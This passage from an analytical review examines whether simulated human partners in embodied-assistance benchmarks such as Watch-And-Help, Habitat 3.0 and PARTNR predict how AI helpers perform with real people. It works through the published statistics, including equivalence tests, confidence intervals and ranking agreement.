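The gap between helpers was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work well with an awkward helper, which the imitation program couldn't do. The same might happen with NOPA. A person who noticed that detours confused Bob could stop making them. Bob's wrong model would then lower his score less, but only because she was making an extra effort to work around it.

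Training with a wider range of partners doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked helper trained with a pool of programs that favoured onion soup. When a person collected only tomatoes, the helper added onions anyway, making a worthless mixture. The pool included partners that played well in different ways, but none that simply preferred tomatoes.

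### How wrong a model can be

Carroll and colleagues show that a nearly right model can fail badly, but they don't show whether it usually does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question mathematically in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their version of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner picks the preferences θ that make a person's actions most likely under its model of how people behave.

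Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any model and any recorded actions there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two sets of preferences. However, the proof makes the person behave oddly at exactly the actions the learner recorded, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

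Their second result is more hopeful. It assumes that the logarithm of an action's probability is strongly concave in θ. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for an option never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. Someone who chooses chocolate over vanilla won't go back to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

Here θ* stands for the person's true preferences and θ̃ for the inferred ones, while π* is how she behaves and π̃ is the model of her behavior. The constant *c* is larger when her actions reveal her preferences more sharply. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts her. Halving it halves the limit on the error, so the limit falls steadily as the model improves. However, the assumption behind this guarantee can fail even in simple navigation tasks, and the guarantee then no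 longer holds.

The divergence is also very sensitive to actions that the model treats as impossible or nearly so. If a person departs from the plan in 5% of steps and the model gives this a probability of 1%, the divergence is about 0.04. At 0.1%, it is about 0.15. At zero, it is infinite and the formula gives no limit. When Bob discards a candidate, he treats an action missing from one predicted plan as impossible under that plan. NOPA doesn't fit the theorem exactly, since its goals are lists of predicates and it can redraw its candidates, but the comparison favours a rule that gives unexpected actions some probability.

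Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people steering a spacecraft to a landing pad in a simple game, and trained an imitation program on the recordings. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads a learner that assumes near-perfect piloting. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the learner's model of the pilot, the learner's error shrank. When the model consisted entirely of the imitation program, it was the same program that had produced the demonstrations, which is the only case NOPA's main test examines.

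Alice's inefficiency may add little difficulty, and so little realism, to the test. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with learners that always assumed the same noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a person who thinks only a few steps ahead may take the biscuits on the counter because she never considered the cake in the next room. A helper that knows this learns little about whether she likes cake, while one that assumes she weighed both concludes that she prefers biscuits. NOPA's Bob has the right model of Alice's inefficiency, so it hinders him little.

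### Comparing models of people in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested several models of people on the same task. One player builds a house from a blueprint in a Minecraft-like world, and a helper that can't see the blueprint has to work out what to build. They recorded five people over 18 episodes and used the recordings to build and check eight models. In half the episodes the person played alone, and in the other half with an experienced human helper.

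Two models pursued the goal without any human data. Three imitated the recordings, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search. The table lists both goal-driven models and, of the other six, only those trained on all the recordings. Cross-entropy here measures how badly a model predicts what people building alone do next, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes |
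|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% |
| Goal-driven, learning and search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation and search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the piKL model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 1 in 7, compared with about 1 in 940 for AlphaZero and about 1 in 200,000 for PPO. The imitation model predicted single actions slightly better than piKL, but its errors accumulated and it built far too slowly.

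Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a helper with each model and tested every helper with all eight, so that no helper was judged only with the model it trained with. The helpers trained with the two goal-driven models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall.

Alice's planner is closer to the goal-driven models than to the others, since it pursues a goal without human data. It may still predict people better than those models do, because its search is limited and its actions are larger than placing one block. The NOPA paper doesn't measure how well the planner predicts human players' actions. That measurement would be useful, and it could be made from recordings of people playing Alice.

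A helper trained with the piKL model also did well with real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house repeatedly under different conditions. They rated this helper 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for a helper trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than when building alone. But no participant worked with a helper trained on a goal-driven model, so the evidence that those helpers are worse comes only from simulated partners.

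### Who plays the person in newer work

*MindZero*, which uses the online challenge, trains a small language model to propose goals that make a person's observed actions likely. In its household experiments, a tree-search planner plays the person in both the 20 episodes that supply the training data and the 16 test episodes. Once the helper has candidate goals, it uses NOPA's method to choose its actions.

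This method is less circular than NOPA because, during training, a larger language model, not the planner, estimates how likely an action is under each goal. That model can draw on what people have written about how they behave at home. The paper describes the household task as partially observable, although its example prompt lists the contents of the fridge and cabinets before the person has done anything.

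The paper's other test, set in a small grid world, is more circular. A planner plays the person, and a planner also judges the actions during training. The prompt for the trained model even includes the simulated person's programmed rule of always going to the nearer of her two objects first. The untrained models used for comparison didn't get this rule. The trained models reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while no untrained model exceeded 1.4%. The simulated person took a random action 15% of the time, so the helpers had to handle some unpredictable behavior, but the paper reports no grid-world test with people.

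In the household task, twelve students took over the person's role in four of the test tasks. *MindZero*'s helper gave them a speedup of 19.7%, about the same as the 19.1% it achieved with the planner over all 16 episodes. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which had no training on the planner's episodes, went from 17.7% with the planner to 23.4% with the students. The helper trained on the planner's behaviour thus outperformed Gemini with the planner but not with the students. The difference with the students was not significant (p = 0.24), so the reversal may be chance, but it is in the direction that circular testing would produce.

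## Is the planner a valid stand-in? Evidence from Watch-And-Help and its online version

Puig and colleagues conclude that their planner behaves similarly to real people in the benchmark's tasks, and that working with it is in general comparable to working with a person. Their case has four premises:

1. Working alone, people and the planner need about the same number of steps.
2. Viewers find the planner's behaviour about as human-like as a person's.
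3. A helper earns about the same score with either partner.
4. The helpers finish in the same order with either partner.

A benchmark depends mostly on the helpers' scores and how the helpers rank. The planner could be a bit slower than people and look a bit odd on video and still show which helper is better. The evidence for all four premises comes from the same 30 tasks, which Puig and colleagues drew at random from the test set, six from each of the five activities. The online version adds a smaller test.

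### What the people did

Six people first controlled Alice with no helper. Two of them did each task, and Puig and colleagues averaged their step counts. People were slightly faster than the planner, but the difference was not significant (t(29) = −1.63, p = .11). This is a paired t-test, which measures the difference between people and the planner on each task, then compares the average difference with how much it varies between tasks. The 29 is the number of tasks minus one. If people and the planner were equally fast on average, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

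Another eight people each watched 15 replays of Alice working alone. They knew her goal but not whether a person or the planner controlled her, and they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that she behaved like a human with that goal. Puig and colleagues asked them to judge her actions and ignore the animation. Replays controlled by the planner averaged 3.38 and those controlled by people averaged 3.72, which again was not a significant difference (t(29) = −1.35, p = .19).

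Viewers rated even the real people only 0.72 above the neutral score of 3, about twice the planner's 0.38. People who pick actions from a menu probably lose many of the small habits that would make them recognisable, which leaves the planner less room to do worse. The sample was also small, with eight viewers rating 15 videos each, or two ratings for each of the 60 videos. Showing viewers both videos of a task and asking which one was the person would probably have been a more sensitive test.

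The viewers' written comments are more informative than the averages. Viewers wrote that people sometimes looked slightly more efficient than the planner because they didn't search in unlikely places and went back and forth between rooms less. The planner's uniform belief and random guesses could explain both differences. The comments are also consistent with the solo test, in which people needed slightly fewer steps than the planner.

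For the test with helpers, 12 people completed 90 trials, seven or eight each. In every trial they worked with the hierarchical planner, the hybrid or the random-goal helper, and everybody met each helper at least twice. The random-goal helper had the same wrong goals as in its trials with the planner. Puig and colleagues then compared the cumulative reward that each helper earned with the two kinds of partner:

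- For the hierarchical planner, the difference was not significant (t(29) = −1.78, p = .1).
- For the hybrid, there was hardly any difference (t(29) = −0.5, p = .62).
- For the random-goal helper, the difference was significant (t(29) = −2.36, p = .03). It did better with people, who stopped competing with it over contested objects.

After each trial, the players also rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. These ratings were consistent with the scores, which supports using speed to measure help, at least among players told to be fast. Because the planner can't give ratings, this agreement isn't evidence about the planner.

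In the online version, Puig and colleagues recruited ten people with no experience of the system for 40 trials on 10 test episodes. In each trial, a person worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, a neural-network alternative or a random-goal helper. The players didn't know which helper they had. The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner, and NOPA's performance did not differ significantly between human and planner partners (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40).

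Speedup in the online test must be very noisy. Spreading 40 trials evenly over 10 episodes and four conditions leaves one trial for each combination, so the person who sets the table alone is usually not the person who sets it with Bob. Suppose an average player needs 100 steps alone and 60 with Bob, a speedup of 0.67. With the same help from Bob, the speedup rises to 120/48 − 1 = 1.5 if the solo player is 20% slower than average and the helped player 20% faster. It falls to 80/72 − 1, or about 0.11, if the solo player is 20% faster and the helped player 20% slower.

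### Why a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. When the data aren't surprising, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to show one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result can't show which is the case. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had drawn this conclusion from a non-significant result. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, likewise warns biologists that p-values can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

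This matters more than usual when researchers hope to find no difference, because noise, which makes it harder to confirm what they expect in most experiments, then makes it easier. If the players had been more erratic, or if there had been ten tasks instead of 30, the differences would probably have been even further from significance and the planner would have looked like a better stand-in.

It is more useful to ask how large the difference could be. Puig and colleagues give no interval for the gap between the viewers' ratings, but one can calculate it from the numbers they report. The gap is 3.72 − 3.38 = 0.34 points. Because t is the gap divided by its standard error, the standard error is 0.34/1.35, or about 0.25. With 30 pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.045 standard errors in each direction:

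0.34 ± 2.045 × 0.25, or about −0.17 to 0.85.

So the viewers' ratings are compatible with the planner looking slightly more human than the people did, and equally compatible with it looking 0.85 points less human. That gap would be larger than the 0.72 points between the real people's rating and "neutral".

A similar calculation shows how large a difference the tests could have detected. The usual standard is an 80% chance of getting a significant result. With 30 pairs, this requires a true difference of about 0.5 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. With the ten pairs in the online test, it requires about 1.0 times.

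Suppose, for example, that the difference between Bob's speedup with a person and with the planner has a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks. A test with thirty tasks would then reliably detect an average gap of about 0.2, and a test with ten tasks would reliably detect a gap of about 0.4. If a helper with a published speedup of 0.5 gave people a speedup of only 0.1, the ten-task test would still miss the gap one time in five.

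Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the tests in Watch-And-Help count tasks and not people. Two runs by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they are worth less than two runs by different people. Suppose that 30% of the variation in step counts, after allowing for the difficulty of each task, comes from who is playing. By the standard formula for grouped samples, the 60 solo runs by six people then reveal about as much about the average person as

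60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16,

runs by 16 different people. The trials with helpers suffer less, since each person did only two or three with a given helper.

### The differences all point the same way

When working alone, people finished faster than the planner, and viewers found them more human-like. Judging by the signs of the test statistics, people also earned more reward than the planner with each of the three helpers. These five results aren't independent, because they share the same tasks and, in part, the same planner. But together they are more consistent with a small real difference than with none.

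The results for the hierarchical planner and the random-goal helper are similar, although Puig and colleagues treat the random-goal helper as the exception and there is a good explanation for why the planner does badly with it. Dividing each t by the square root of 30 gives a difference of 0.33 standard deviations for the hierarchical planner and 0.43 for the random-goal helper, compared with 0.09 for the hybrid. The reported p-value of .1 for the hierarchical planner is rounded up from about .086. That is above the usual threshold of .05 and the random-goal helper's p-value is below it, but this is little evidence that the two helpers behave differently.

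Reward can be higher with people even if Bob doesn't help them more. Cumulative reward depends on the total number of steps, so a faster Alice raises it whatever Bob does. Suppose the planner needs 120 steps alone and 80 with Bob, while a person needs 105 alone and 70 with Bob. The speedup is 0.5 for both, but the reward is 0.68 with the planner and 0.72 with the person. The difference for the hierarchical planner may simply be due to people searching better.

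The same mixing can also hide a real difference. If Bob helped people less than he helped the planner, but people were faster when working alone, the two effects could cancel and the rewards would match. Puig and colleagues also report no significant difference in the other objective measures, apart from the random-goal helper's success rate, but the test statistics they print are for cumulative reward. Speedup would be the better measure here because it accounts for each partner's solo speed, although it also includes noise from the solo runs.

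### What an equivalence test would require

Researchers have a standard way to show that two things are close enough. They first choose the largest difference in either direction that would be too small to matter, which sets the lower and upper equivalence bounds. They then test whether the true difference lies between the bounds, which in practice means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval around the observed difference falls between them. Lakens recommends this method, which comes from drug research, where companies use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

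In the chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* of his online textbook, Lakens works through a case much like the viewers' ratings. Two groups of 15 people differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers care only about differences of at least half a point. The difference isn't significant (p = .42), but the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which extends past −0.5. The researchers therefore can't conclude that the groups differ, or that any difference is too small to matter. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would just fit between −0.5 and 0.5.

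With the same bound of half a point, the viewers' ratings of Alice would also be inconclusive, because their 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.77. The table applies the method to all the comparisons. Its figures are calculated from the published t statistics, in standard deviations of the paired differences. Positive numbers mean people were faster, looked more human-like or earned more reward. For NOPA, the sign shows only the direction of the reported statistic.

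| Comparison of people with the planner | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steps alone | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.61 |
| Viewers' ratings | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Reward with the hierarchical planner | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Reward with the hybrid | 0.09 | −0.22 to 0.40 |
| Reward with the random-goal helper | 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| NOPA's performance | 0.28 | −0.30 to 0.85 |

With a generous bound of 0.5 standard deviations, only the hybrid would pass. This supports using the planner as a stand-in, because the hybrid was the only helper in these trials that had trained with it. A helper can evidently train with the planner and then earn about the same reward with people. Puig and colleagues did not test a helper trained with people, so we don't know whether the hybrid would have learned more that way. Passing a bound chosen after seeing the results is also weaker evidence than passing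 one chosen beforehand.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Lakens gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of showing it when the true difference is exactly zero. For paired data like these, they are about 35 tasks for a bound of 0.5 standard deviations, 96 for 0.3 and 215 for 0.2. The numbers rise if there is a small real difference, as there almost certainly is between a person and a program. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* describes true effects of exactly zero as very rare in psychology generally, so that usually only an effect's direction and size remain to be determined.

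A sensible bound for a benchmark depends on the gaps between helpers. To trust a lead of 0.1 in speedup, researchers need to know that using the planner instead of people shifts the gap between two helpers by less than that. Suppose this shift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4. The bound is then a quarter of a standard deviation, and the test needs about 137 tasks, each done by people with both helpers. A study of that size is large but possible for a benchmark that many groups use.

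### Three helpers in the same order

Comparing how the helpers rank avoids some of these problems. It doesn't matter if people are faster than the planner, as long as the same helper does better with both. In Watch-And-Help and its online version, the ranking stayed the same when people replaced the planner.

But three helpers can be ranked in only six orders, so if the scores with people had been noise, they would have matched the planner's ranking one time in six. One of the three was also designed to fail, because its goal was chosen at random. Almost any partner would do worst with a helper that works against their goal, for example by clearing a table they are trying to set. If the random-goal helper is bound to come last, the other two match by chance half the time. The probability of a perfect match across both studies is then one in four, compared with one in 36 if every order were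 equally likely.

The test is also weak at catching a wrong order when two helpers perform similarly. Suppose people do a tenth of a standard deviation better with the helper that ranks second when paired with the planner. The observed order would still match the planner's about 29% of the time with 30 tasks, and about 38% of the time with ten.

A match in rankings would be much stronger evidence with more helpers, since five helpers can finish in 120 orders. The helpers would have to be of similar quality, though, because every partner would give the lowest ranks to helpers that act at random or can't put anything down. The informative comparisons are between helpers that are good in different ways, such as one that finds things quickly and one that is better at staying out of the way.

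### Whose demonstrations Bob watched

In the Watch-And-Help trials, people controlled Alice only in the Help stage, so Bob was probably helping a person based on a recording of Alice under the planner's control.

Puig and colleagues don't say this explicitly about the human trials, but their materials suggest it. Each task in the benchmark comes with its own demonstration, and the trials used tasks from the existing test set. In the notes to their code, they explain that a planner generated the episodes for the Watch stage and that the tasks in the Help test set match those in the Watch test set. In their conference slides, they likewise sample a task, generate a demonstration and have the model predict the goal before Bob starts helping.

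If so, the trials don't test whether Bob can infer a goal from watching a person, and the goal model could be much worse at this without affecting the scores. Its results on the test set with two-activity goals show how much such a decline could matter. Only 68% of the predicates it named on that set were correct, and it found only 64% of the true ones. Alice finished 95.4% of these tasks alone but only 88.6% with the hierarchical planner helping, and the speedup was 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the poorer help to the poorer goal recognition.

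Watch-And-Help already had the data to test how well its goal model infers goals from people's actions. The six people in the solo test had produced 60 runs of Alice pursuing a known goal without help, which is what a demonstration is, so the model could have been run on these. The fair comparison would be with the planner's solo runs on the same tasks, since the model's training data did not include the apartments in the Help tests.

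The online test does better here because Bob had to infer the goal from the person's actions, so any trouble he had understanding people affected his performance. But nothing was hidden in the apartment, so the test couldn't show how people search. Neither study included a trial in which a person searched for things while the helper learned from what that person did.

### A person with the planner's options

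The players used a web page that listed the objects they could see at each step. They clicked on an object and chose an action from a menu, such as opening it or walking towards it. They could also move and turn with the arrow keys. Puig and colleagues deliberately matched these options to the planner's. This is a sensible control, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from what the players and the planner could see or do instead of from their plans.

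It also means that the people could do almost nothing the planner couldn't. They could not, for example, point at a cupboard, call from another room or carry a stack of plates on a tray. They also knew the exact goal and were told to be fast, so they didn't have to remember how many forks to fetch and had no reason to change the goal partway through. The planner resembles people who do its task under its conditions, but it may be less like people in a real kitchen.

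The score counts steps, not seconds, and the players chose from a fresh set of options at each step. A person who stopped to think about where the wine glasses might be was apparently not penalized. In a home, thinking and working out what a helper is doing both take time. The tests don't count this time for people, just as they don't count the planner's computing time.

The players were also strangers in the apartment. Common sense gave them some advantage over the planner, but they didn't know which cabinet held the wine glasses. A resident usually knows and goes straight to it, while even a sensible visitor searches 1.6 places on average in the earlier example with four possible places. The players were therefore closer to the planner than residents would be, and a helper that is mainly good at finding things would probably be less useful to a resident than to a player or the planner.

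Players also had only two or three trials with each helper, too few to show how people change as they get used to one. Some players clearly noticed that Bob was behaving strangely, but they could hardly have learned which tasks to leave to him.

### Large tests with the planner and small ones with people

Puig and colleagues recommend training helpers with the planner, then testing them with the planner on a large set of tasks and with people on a smaller but representative set. They describe this procedure as scalable and comprehensive.

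Testing mostly with the planner is scalable because most episodes need no people. The small test with people showed that tests with the planner had underrated the random-goal helper, and the players' behaviour explained why. A large test with the planner alone would not have revealed this. Thirty tasks with people are a reasonable check for big failures.

The word "comprehensive" is harder to accept. The 30 tasks represent the benchmark's five activities evenly, but 12 players can't represent the range of people who might want help at home. The ten in the online test had an average age of 32. Each new helper also needs its own trials with people, because results with the planner may match results with people for the hybrid but not for a helper that has learned to exploit some quirk of the planner.

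The two kinds of test would work better together if researchers reported how closely the planner's scores track people's from task to task. Matching averages don't show this, since Bob could have an average speedup of 0.5 with both partners while helping the planner mostly with groceries and people mostly with dishes. If the scores rise and fall together, researchers can use the large test with the planner to make the small test with people more precise, by correcting for whether the small test drew easy or hard tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, this correction removes about half of the variance, so 30 trials with people would be as precise as about 59 without it. If the correlation were near zero, the planner's 500 episodes would add nothing to the estimate from those 30 trials. Puig and colleagues don't report the correlation, but they could calculate it from the scores they already have.

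## What later benchmarks found when people replaced the simulated partner

Tests with a simulated partner can rank two helpers correctly but mismeasure how much each one helps. Suppose one helper has a speedup of 0.5 with the simulated partner and another has 0.3, but with people these fall to 0.2 and 0.1. A researcher choosing between the two would still choose correctly, but someone deciding whether either is worth having at home would be badly misled. They would be misled even more if the speedups with people were 0.1 and −0.1, because the second helper would then slow its owner down.

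The trials in Watch-And-Help and its online version were too small to settle either question. Two later benchmarks each tested the same helpers with simulated partners and with people, using more participants than the earlier trials. Their simulated partners also work differently from Alice's planner, so the results can show whether another kind of program is a better substitute for a person.

### Habitat 3.0: partners that keep to their own object

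Habitat 3.0 puts a four-legged robot and a humanoid figure in a furnished house. In its rearrangement task, they move two objects to new places. The robot knows from the start where both objects are and where they belong, so it doesn't have to search or infer a goal. The hard part is dividing the work, ideally so that each moves one object. The robot can sense where the humanoid is but not what it intends to do.

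Puig and colleagues trained several robots that differed only in their practice partners, and later tested two of them with people:

- The single-partner robot ("Learn-Single" in the paper) practised with one humanoid, which was learning the task at the same time.
- The varied-partner robot ("Plan-Pop3") practised with scripted humanoids that moved one object, the other object, or both.

Before the trials with people, both robots worked with ten simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar. Six had learned the task in training and tended to focus on one of the two objects. The other four followed scripts: one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still. Then 30 people took control of the humanoid with a keyboard and mouse. Each did ten episodes alone and ten with each robot.

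| Measure | Single-partner robot, simulated partners | Varied-partner robot, simulated partners | Single-partner robot, people | Varied-partner robot, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

Relative efficiency is speedup plus one, so 134% means a speedup of 0.34. With simulated partners, the two robots seemed almost no help on average, with speedups of 0.06 and 0.02. With people, the speedups were 0.34 and 0.23.

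The low simulated averages come largely from episodes in which both partners went for the same object. The single-partner robot had learned to take one object and leave the other. This works well when the partner takes the other object, and with its training partner the robot succeeded in 98.5% of episodes and reached a relative efficiency of 159%. When the partner goes for the robot's object instead, nobody moves the other one and time runs out.

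Such a robot can succeed with two of the four scripted partners: the one that moves both objects and the one that moves the object the robot leaves. If the six learned partners were evenly divided between the two objects, it would also succeed with three of those. By this rough count, it would succeed with five of the ten partners, very close to the reported 51%. Efficiency probably splits in a similar way. If half the partners were at 159% and half at 53%, the average would be 106%, even though no partner was near that figure.

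People avoided this problem by changing their plans. Puig and colleagues report that participants worked out what the robot seemed to be trying to do and quickly adjusted, or moved aside to let it pass. If the robot was heading for the lamp, for example, they could take the other object. None of the scripted partners could adapt in this way, rather than just react.

The robots ranked the same with simulated partners as with people on two of three measures. With both simulated and human partners, the single-partner robot was more efficient and the varied-partner robot did more of the work. On success, the varied-partner robot led by 21 points in simulation, but the two robots tied with people. A developer who chose by simulated success would have picked the varied-partner robot, even though people were, if anything, slower with it.

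Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can give an indication of how robots will rank with people. The evidence for this is thin, because two robots would rank the same way in both tests by chance half the time on any one measure. The efficiency ranking was also unclear with both kinds of partner. With simulated partners, the robots averaged 106% and 102%, with spreads of 34 and 15 points. With people, the robots differed by 78 steps in roughly 1,000, which just missed significance (p = .053).

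There is stronger evidence that the simulated tests got the size of the speedup wrong, though the simulated and human figures were calculated differently. With simulated partners, Puig and colleagues compared the humanoid's time alone with the joint time in each episode. A person who repeats an episode already knows it, so for human partners they estimated an average time for each condition and divided one average by the other.

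The difference in averaging methods probably didn't inflate the human figures. The simulated figures were lower even though they came from averaging each episode's ratio of solo to joint time, which tends to give higher results when joint times vary a lot. For example, suppose a partner needs 100 steps alone in each of two episodes, and 50 and 150 steps with the robot. Averaging the two ratios gives 133%, while dividing the average times gives 100%.

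### PARTNR: a language model plays the person

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the stand-in. It has 100,000 household tasks written in ordinary language, such as removing the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates. Some tasks include steps that only the person can do, such as washing a dish or filling a kettle. Both partners receive the instruction, so the helper doesn't have to infer the goal from the person's actions, but in the main tests both must find the objects.

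At each decision, the simulated person's program gives the model Llama 3.1 70B a written description of what is known about the house and a history of actions. The model picks an action from a list, such as exploring a room, picking up an object or waiting. The main helper uses the same model in nearly the same way, so the simulated person and the helper are similar programs, as in Watch-And-Help.

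A second helper uses a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on episodes where the larger model succeeded. It takes about half a second per decision, compared with 4.6 seconds for the larger model.

Chang and colleagues then recruited 129 people for 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks. People did the tasks alone, in pairs with one person controlling the robot, or with one of the two helpers. The table gives speedups calculated from average step counts, comparing each partner with the same kind of partner working alone.

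| Helper | Language-model partner, validation tasks | People, validation tasks | Language-model partner, test tasks | People, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Small fine-tuned model | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| A second person | – | 0.29 | – | 0.48 |

The two helpers looked equally unhelpful on both sets of tasks when their partner was a language model. With human partners, the fine-tuned helper was clearly better on both sets, and it saved time on the test tasks.

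Chang and colleagues write that both helpers slowed people down and that the test set shows the same effect. But their test set figures show a slowdown only with the large model. People needed 3,938 steps alone, 4,080 with the large model and 3,403 with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's saving of 535 steps is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise.

The test tasks also give the clearest case of a stand-in ranking helpers wrongly. With the language-model partner, the large model succeeded more often than the fine-tuned model, 63% against 51%, and was slightly faster. With people, both succeeded 87% of the time, and the fine-tuned model was 677 steps faster.

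#### The clock

The most likely reason is that the simulated test doesn't count the time a helper spends thinking. The fine-tuned model makes each decision more than eight times as fast, but with the simulated partner this barely changed the number of steps on the validation tasks (3,229 against 3,295). The simulation apparently pauses while a model decides what to do, whereas a human player keeps acting.

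The delays are long enough to matter. In the simulated validation runs, the large model made about 15 decisions per episode, which would take 69 seconds at 4.6 seconds each. The fine-tuned model made about 13, which would take 7 seconds at half a second each. A task took people three to five minutes, so the large model would be idle for roughly a quarter of that time. Chang and colleagues ran the models on different hardware in the trials with people, so the real delays may have been somewhat different, but they too attribute the fine-tuned helper's advantage to its speed.

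A simulation that pauses for the helper's decisions would miss the advantage even if the language model imitated a person perfectly. Researchers could fix this error without recruiting human participants by letting the simulated person keep acting while the helper decides.

#### Success

With the large model as helper, validation success was 73% for the simulated partner and 91% for people. Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to people's ability to work around the helper's mistakes, which the simulated partner can't do. That may be true, but this comparison doesn't show it. Working alone, the simulated partner also succeeded 73% of the time and people 93%, so the gap is mainly due to people being better at the tasks.

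The rules were different too. People could attempt each task up to three times, and after a failure they received an explanation of what had gone wrong. Chang and colleagues kept the successful attempt, or the best one if all had failed. Suppose the language model and its helper had also had three attempts, each with an independent 73% chance of success. They would have succeeded at least once with probability

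1 − 0.27³, or about 0.98.

This estimate is too generous, because they are likely to fail again at a task they have failed once. But it shows that the retry rule alone could account for the whole gap. By the same calculation, a 91% success rate after three attempts requires only about 55% per attempt.

The test tasks offer better evidence that people cope with a poor helper. The language model's success rate fell from 68% alone to 51% with the fine-tuned helper, while people's fell only from 89% to 87%. The retry rule makes the drop for people look smaller, but probably not by much. If attempts were independent, people's success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 52% to 49%, still much less than the model's 17-point drop.

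#### Who does the work

The large-model helper did about 60% of the subtasks when its partner was the language model and 16% when its partner was a person. The first figure covers only successful episodes, which may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

The simulated pair were two copies of the same model working at the same speed with similar information, so unsurprisingly they shared the work fairly evenly. A person working beside a helper that keeps stopping to think will do most of the task before the helper gets started. But delay is only part of the explanation, since even the fast fine-tuned helper did just 26% of the subtasks when working with people.

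When two people worked together, the one controlling the robot did 59% of the subtasks, close to the robot's share in the simulated pair. The benchmark is meant to predict what happens when one partner is a robot, so the simulation could look realistic in a comparison with human pairs without predicting this well.

The Llama models date from 2024, so these results are little guide to how useful a current helper would be, but they are more informative about the method of testing with simulated partners. Across Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR, replacing the simulated partner with people changed six speedups by between −0.05 and +0.40. Five of the six were better with people, but the changes varied too much for a fixed correction to turn a simulated speedup into a human one.

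### Partners that talk, refuse or change their minds

Alice can't speak, and she can physically handle everything in her apartment. Several benchmarks changed one of these traits but little else about the simulated person.

*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, which presents the CoELA system, and *GOMA* both add messages to household tasks in VirtualHome. Both papers also report small user studies, with 12 participants in GOMA's. In CoELA's study, people trusted the helper more when it communicated in natural language, a result that only a study with people could show.

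Two benchmarks from 2024, *Smart Help* and *CHAIC*, give the simulated person physical limits. In *CHAIC*, for example, she may use a wheelchair or be unable to reach high places. These limits change which help is useful. The helper should fetch the bowl from the top shelf and leave her the one on the table. But the limits don't by themselves make her more responsive to the helper, since a planner with a shorter reach can still go after the same wine glass as the helper until time runs out.

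#### A setting for helpfulness

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that needs help from the person, the reverse of the usual problem. The system, MICoBot, negotiates over who does which step. One task is to fetch a bowl, a package and scissors, cut the package open and pour out the contents. The robot can't use scissors, so the task fails unless the person does the cutting.

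In simulation, a language model generated the person's speech. The researchers set the person's helpfulness to one of four levels between 0 and 1, and mood to positive or negative. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times for every robot system. In the real trials, 18 people sat on a sofa in a mock apartment and could do their own work while a wheeled robot with an arm did its share of the task. The researchers mainly compared MICoBot with a robot that let a language model divide the work.

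On the package task, MICoBot succeeded in 64% of simulated trials and the rival in 45%. With six real participants, MICoBot succeeded every time and the rival five times out of six. Both systems did much better with people. MICoBot's lead looks similar in both settings, at 19 points in simulation and 17 with people, but the 17-point lead comes from a single failed trial.

The gap between MICoBot and its rival was very different in the other two real tasks. MICoBot completed each of them with four out of six people, while the rival never completed either, mostly because it kept assigning itself steps it couldn't do. Simulated people were used only in the package task, so the simulation results didn't show this.

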